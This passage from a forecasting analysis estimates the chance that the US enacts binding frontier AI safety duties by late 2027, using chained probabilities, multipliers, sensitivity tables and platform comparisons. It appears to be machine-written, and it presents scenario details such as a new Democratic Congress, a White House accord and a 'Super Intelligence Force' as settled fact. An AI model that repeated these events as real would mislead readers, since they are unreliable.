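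The forecast also depends on the exact closing date. If Trump signs the defense bill in mid-December 2027, as he did in 2025, the bill most likely to carry a frontier safety duty will become law about two weeks after the window closes. If the question ran to 31 December 2027, the forecast should be higher, perhaps 9% instead of 7%.

The next step replaces the base rate with a chain of probabilities for the new Congress. The chain covers any bill that contains frontier safety duties, so rival proposals need no separate allowances. Its values do not yet account for the summer's incidents or any unusual lobbying.

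- House passage, 55%. Democrats need no Republican votes, but committee chairs are protecting their territory and Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still has no public text.
- Senate passage, given House passage, 25%. This is about twice the typical rate for a bill that has passed one chamber. A few Republicans want some kind of safety law, but the September talks failed over its terms.
- Agreement on one text by 4 December 2027, 70%. Leaders who had found 60 votes would want to finish, but they might run out of time.
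- Signature or override, 45%. This assumes a 40% chance that Trump signs and, if he refuses, a 1 in 12 chance that Congress overrides him, in line with his record: 0.40 + 0.60 × 1/12 = 0.45.

The product is 0.55 × 0.25 × 0.70 × 0.45, or 4.3%. Anyone who knows the base rate will tend to choose stage values that agree with it, so the closeness of the two numbers is not independent support for either. The chain is more useful for locating disagreements, because two people who both forecast 4% may have opposite views of the Senate and the president.

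Splitting the forecast into factors also helps answer questions that a base rate can't, such as what would happen if Democrats abolished the filibuster. The chance of Senate passage might rise from 25% to 75%. But Trump would be much less likely to sign a bill passed with only Democratic votes, and Congress would be very unlikely to override his veto, so the last factor might fall to 20%. The product would be 5.8%, only 1.5 points higher than before.

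### Applying the two multipliers

The lobbying and incident multipliers apply only to statutes, so they have to come before any executive order enters the calculation.

The central value for lobbying is 1.1, as suggested earlier for any safety statute. The election gives no reason to lower it. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that super PACs that favor faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories.

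For incidents, 1.3 is safer than the earlier 1.5, because the chain already accounts for the new Democratic leadership. November's computer outages, which hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, don't justify a higher number. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said an investigation had found no cyberattack.

The odds equivalent to 4.3% are 0.045. Multiplied by 1.1 and 1.3, they become 0.065, a probability of 6.1%.

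The estimated chance that the current Congress enacts frontier duties stays at 0.6%. House Republicans hope to pass their summer AI bill before 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, and Jay Obernolte says the talks have made significant progress. But the part of the bill that Vedomosti describes would fund a federal center for AI standards at $100 million a year, which would not bind any company. The estimate already reflects the incidents and the state of the talks, so no multiplier applies. The total for a frontier statute is 1 − 0.939 × 0.994, or 6.6%.

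### Adding executive orders and other AI laws

The earlier estimate for an executive order that creates a general safety duty was 7% a year, and it stays at about that level. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was weighing whether to give the September accord legal force, which makes an order more likely. Officials have since met the companies and set voluntary deadlines instead, which roughly offsets that increase.

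With a for the statute and b for the order, the formula for independent events gives:

P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − 0.934 × 0.93 = 13.2%

The two are probably not independent. A disaster could lead to both in the same year, although an early order could also take pressure off Congress. Suppose the first effect is stronger and an order is twice as likely in the cases where a statute passes. The overlap is then 2ab instead of ab:

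P = a + b − 2ab = 0.066 + 0.07 − 0.009 = 12.7%

The correction is only half a point because both events are unlikely. It would be larger if either were close to 50%.

The broadest question needs an estimate for AI laws that don't concern frontier safety. A children's chatbot law is the best candidate, since both parties have sponsored one and Trump would find it awkward to veto. A rough chain of 60% for passing the House, 40% for passing the Senate, 65% for agreeing on a text and 80% for signature gives about 12%. Combining that with the 6.6%, again doubling the overlap, gives 17%.

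Chip limits have about an 89% chance of becoming law in the defense bill. If a loosely worded question about "binding duties aimed at AI" counted them, the probability would rise sharply, to 1 − 0.11 × 0.83, or about 91%.

### Low, central and high cases

The low and high columns use pessimistic and optimistic values that an informed person could still defend.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
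| House passes frontier duties | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Senate passes them, given House passage | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Chambers agree on a text in time | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Trump signs or Congress overrides | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Lobbying multiplier | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Incident multiplier | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Enactment before 3 January 2027 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Binding executive order | 2% | 7% | 15% |
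| Other AI statute | 5% | 12% | 25% |

| Question | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI duty | 6% | 17% | 40% |
| Frontier statute | 1% | 7% | 31% |
| Frontier statute or order | 3% | 13% | 37% |

The outer columns assume that every input is off in the same direction, which is unlikely but not absurd. Someone who is too pessimistic about Republican senators is probably too pessimistic about Trump as well, since both respond to the same voters.

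Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter. For a frontier statute, the results are:

| Input changed | With the low value | With the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Senate passage | 4.3% | 10.2% |
| Signature or override | 4.7% | 8.6% |
| Lobbying multiplier | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| Incident multiplier | 5.3% | 8.8% |
| House passage | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| Agreed text | 5.8% | 7.5% |

The chance of Senate passage affects this forecast the most, so an hour spent finding out which four Republicans might vote to end debate is more useful than an hour spent on House Democrats' plans. For the question that also counts executive orders, the chance of an order matters most, and the forecast is 8% with the low value for that chance and 20% with the high value. For the broadest question, varying the chance of some other AI law moves the forecast from 11% to 28%, but counting chip limits changes it much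 more.

### Comparison with the platforms

The main platform forecasts date from before the election. The yearly figures below assume a constant hazard.

Metaculus' 2026 question is closest to the wording that counts executive orders. Its July forecast, equivalent to 42% a year, is more than three times the 13% forecast here and slightly above the high case. Outdated estimates and the government's interventions that summer probably explain part of the gap, and officials have since relied on voluntary deadlines. A forecaster who thinks the July forecast was right should look first at the input for executive orders, because no plausible change to the input for Congress alone would close the gap.

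Metaculus' longer-term question, on mandatory safety checks by January 2029, implied a probability of about 12% a year in August 2025. That nearly matches the 13%, but the match is partly a coincidence, because the question also counts agency regulations, which would raise its probability, and it opened before the incidents and the election.

Polymarket's contract is closer to the "any AI duty" question. Its price on 3 June was 9%, equivalent to 15% a year, which is near the 17% forecast here. Three weeks earlier its price was 28%, equivalent to about 41% a year. So little money was behind either price that neither is strong evidence for or against the forecast.

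The RAND crowd's forecast is the strongest evidence for a number below 17%. Its 1% in August 2025 is equivalent to only 2.6% a year, even though its question would also count a children's chatbot law. Raising 2.6% to 17% multiplies the odds by nearly eight. The new majority, the incidents and the change in OpenAI's position could together justify a large increase, but eightfold is a lot. The crowd reports whole percentages, so it may have meant anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. Even so, anyone who trusts its judgment has reason to move some way toward the low case.

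### Events that should change the estimate

The multipliers below are rough judgments about the odds as of 4 December. "Statute" means the frontier statute, and "order" means a binding executive order.

| Date | Event | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Companies' deadlines under the White House accord | Order × 1.3 if a company openly misses one; almost no change if all comply |
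| 3 January | New Congress convenes and can change its rules | Statute × 1.3 if the Senate abolishes the filibuster; × 1.05 for a new AI committee |
| 12 February | Deadline for the Super Intelligence Force | Order × 6 if it proposes compulsory incident reporting; × 0.5 if everything stays voluntary |
| 13 April | One hundred days into the new Congress | Statute × 1.5 if a committee has approved a frontier bill; × 0.8 if none has |
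| Start of the August recess | Last practical point for an unhurried Senate debate | Statute × 2 if the House has passed a frontier bill; × 0.6 if it hasn't |
| 30 September | Federal fiscal year ends | Statute × 6 if leaders put frontier duties in a spending bill; × 0.9 otherwise |
| Any date | Senate ends debate on a House-passed frontier bill | Statute × 5, on top of House passage |
| Any date | AI incident with many deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Statute × 4; order × 3 |

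CNA reports that, besides hiring auditors and setting minimum standards, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams by the end of December and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. If a company missed either deadline, officials who want mandatory rules would have their best argument for them.

The April date comes from Van Hollen, who lost the leadership race. He promised to pursue basic AI safety legislation within his first 100 days as majority leader, according to IBTimes UK. Schumer isn't bound by that promise, but April is a convenient time to check whether the Senate's new leaders are treating AI as urgent.

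Investigations could also produce news at any time. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, list Democrats' plans to investigate technology companies once they can issue subpoenas. A hearing by itself should barely change the forecast. If subpoenaed documents revealed a serious incident that a company had hidden, a forecaster could treat it as a new incident, with a multiplier of 1.5 to 2.

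Each pair of multipliers should balance. If good news would raise a forecast, its absence must lower it; otherwise the forecaster should raise the estimate today. Suppose there is a 12% chance that the task force proposes compulsory reporting by the February deadline. Multiplying the odds of an order by 6 raises its chance from 7% to 31%, and multiplying them by 0.5 lowers it to 3.6%. The weighted average is 0.12 × 31% + 0.88 × 3.6%, or 6.9%, almost exactly the original 7%.

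The events also overlap, since House passage normally follows committee approval. A forecaster who used 1.5 in April should therefore multiply by only 2/1.5, or 1.3, when the House votes. The multipliers for missed milestones already allow for lost time, so she shouldn't lower the estimate again because fewer days remain. If she ignores the milestones and assumes a constant hazard, the 6.6% falls to 3.4% by early June. That drop is too steep, because a bill introduced in January could hardly have become law by then anyway. An estimate of about 5% would be more sensible.
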